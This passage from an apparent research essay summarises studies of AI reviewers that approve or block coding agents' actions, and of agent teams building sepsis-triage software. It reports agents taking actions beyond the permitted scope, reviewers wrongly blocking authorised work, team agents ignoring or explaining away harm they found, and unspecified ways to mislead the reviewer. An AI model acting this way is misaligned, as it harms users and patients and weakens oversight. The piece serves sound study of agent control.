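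Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a typical 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stay within the sandbox, and the reviewer approves 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent finds a safer route in four cases and asks the user in three. The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic actions that went too far and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections. Its 99.1% approval rate on real requests is harder to interpret, because the comparison used requests that users had approved, and users approve almost everything. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and warn that it does not guarantee security.

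An outside test produced much worse figures. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks with deliberately incomplete instructions. For example, a user asks an agent to delete old files from an experiment but does not say whose files it may delete. The products' reviewers approved 54% to 93% of actions outside the intended scope.

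These rates are partly unfair to the reviewers, because in 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool's output. Yang and colleagues therefore added a sentence stating the permitted scope and asked the reviewers to judge the same actions again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | With scope stated | Authorised actions blocked | With scope stated |
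|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the scope reduced both misses and wrong blocks, while stronger models did not reliably help. With a stronger reviewer model, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer and Claude Code counts a refusal as a block. Wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134 in a separate set of 224 authorised actions.

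The agents also did better when they repeated the 128 tasks with the scope stated. None proposed an out-of-scope action, and the share of tasks that ended correctly rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. This is the best evidence here that limits need not make agents less useful. However, the sentences stating the scope came from the benchmark's answers, so they were complete and correct, which a busy manager's instructions often are not.

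Even a clear scope does not settle every case. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible. A company that wants authorisation to be a strict requirement has to prevent a low risk rating from overriding it.

Yang and colleagues' test is more relevant to the payroll email than the companies' own figures. "Share with the team" doesn't specify who may receive the report, just as the request to delete old files didn't specify whose files it covered. Anthropic found a similar weakness in most of the misses it examined, where the classifier identified the action as dangerous but accepted a vague instruction as consent. A model may therefore judge an obviously destructive command better than a tired person would, but still judge poorly whether the customer belongs to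 the team.

### Why agents in a team may not escalate

An approver can decide only the cases that someone refers. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one coding agent with a team of a manager and eight coders, all running the same model, and found that agents in teams are less likely to notice a problem or act on it. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases, but the cost limit made this impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

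With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. With Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, the gap was about 35 points. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's safety when it works alone is therefore a poor predictor of its safety in a team.

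Agents in the sepsis teams tested the finished software less often than the single agent did, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix harm they had found. Some ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's responsibility. Across all five models, these differences accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. On the news task, they consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

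Neither telling coders to escalate safety concerns to the manager nor having them review each other's work reliably closed the gap. Naming one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and the power to change any file, worked better. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. The specification seems to have made agents' individual decisions more cautious, but it did little to make them test more.

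Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and they tested choices between safety and cost, which differ from obeying a permission. Still, their result should concern companies that rely on agents to escalate. The sales agent may assume that the finance agent has checked the report, while the finance agent assumes that the sales agent will check the recipient. If neither identifies a problem, an instruction to "ask if concerned" will not lead either one to escalate.

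A company could make one agent responsible for checking everything that leaves, and let it see the records from all three platforms. Giving that agent the power to change any file, as in the experiment, would make it an attractive target for prompt injection. Letting it read the records and hold emails, but not rewrite or send them, would be safer. The enforcement point should also refer certain actions to an approver automatically, so that approval requests don't depend on an agent noticing a problem.

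### Measurements that would settle the question

A decisive test would give the same matched pairs of requests, such as the two versions of the budget report, to people, to models and to people assisted by models. For each arrangement, researchers would report *C*, the share of authorised work finished on time, and the minutes approvers spent. The people should be those who normally hold the authority, such as heads of finance, and should work with the system for weeks.

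Bad requests would also have to be as rare as they are in real work. If one request in 1,000 is bad, researchers need about 100,000 requests to observe 100 bad ones. They could pool data from several companies to reach that number, or insert harmless imitations of bad requests, as Anthropic did.

Each request should come in three versions, one with the scope as the user wrote it, one with the scope stated completely, and one with a mistake in the scope. If *C* were high only when the scope was complete, companies would gain more from clearer instructions than from better approvers. If people's catch rate fell over the weeks even with complete information, approvals could not be the main protection against frequent risks.

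Researchers should give the same tasks to single agents and to teams that combine models from several makers, with and without an agent responsible for the final check. They would count how often agents escalated when they should have and how often they escalated needlessly. They would also need to record how many bad actions never reached an approver, because even the best approver in the study could not have stopped those.
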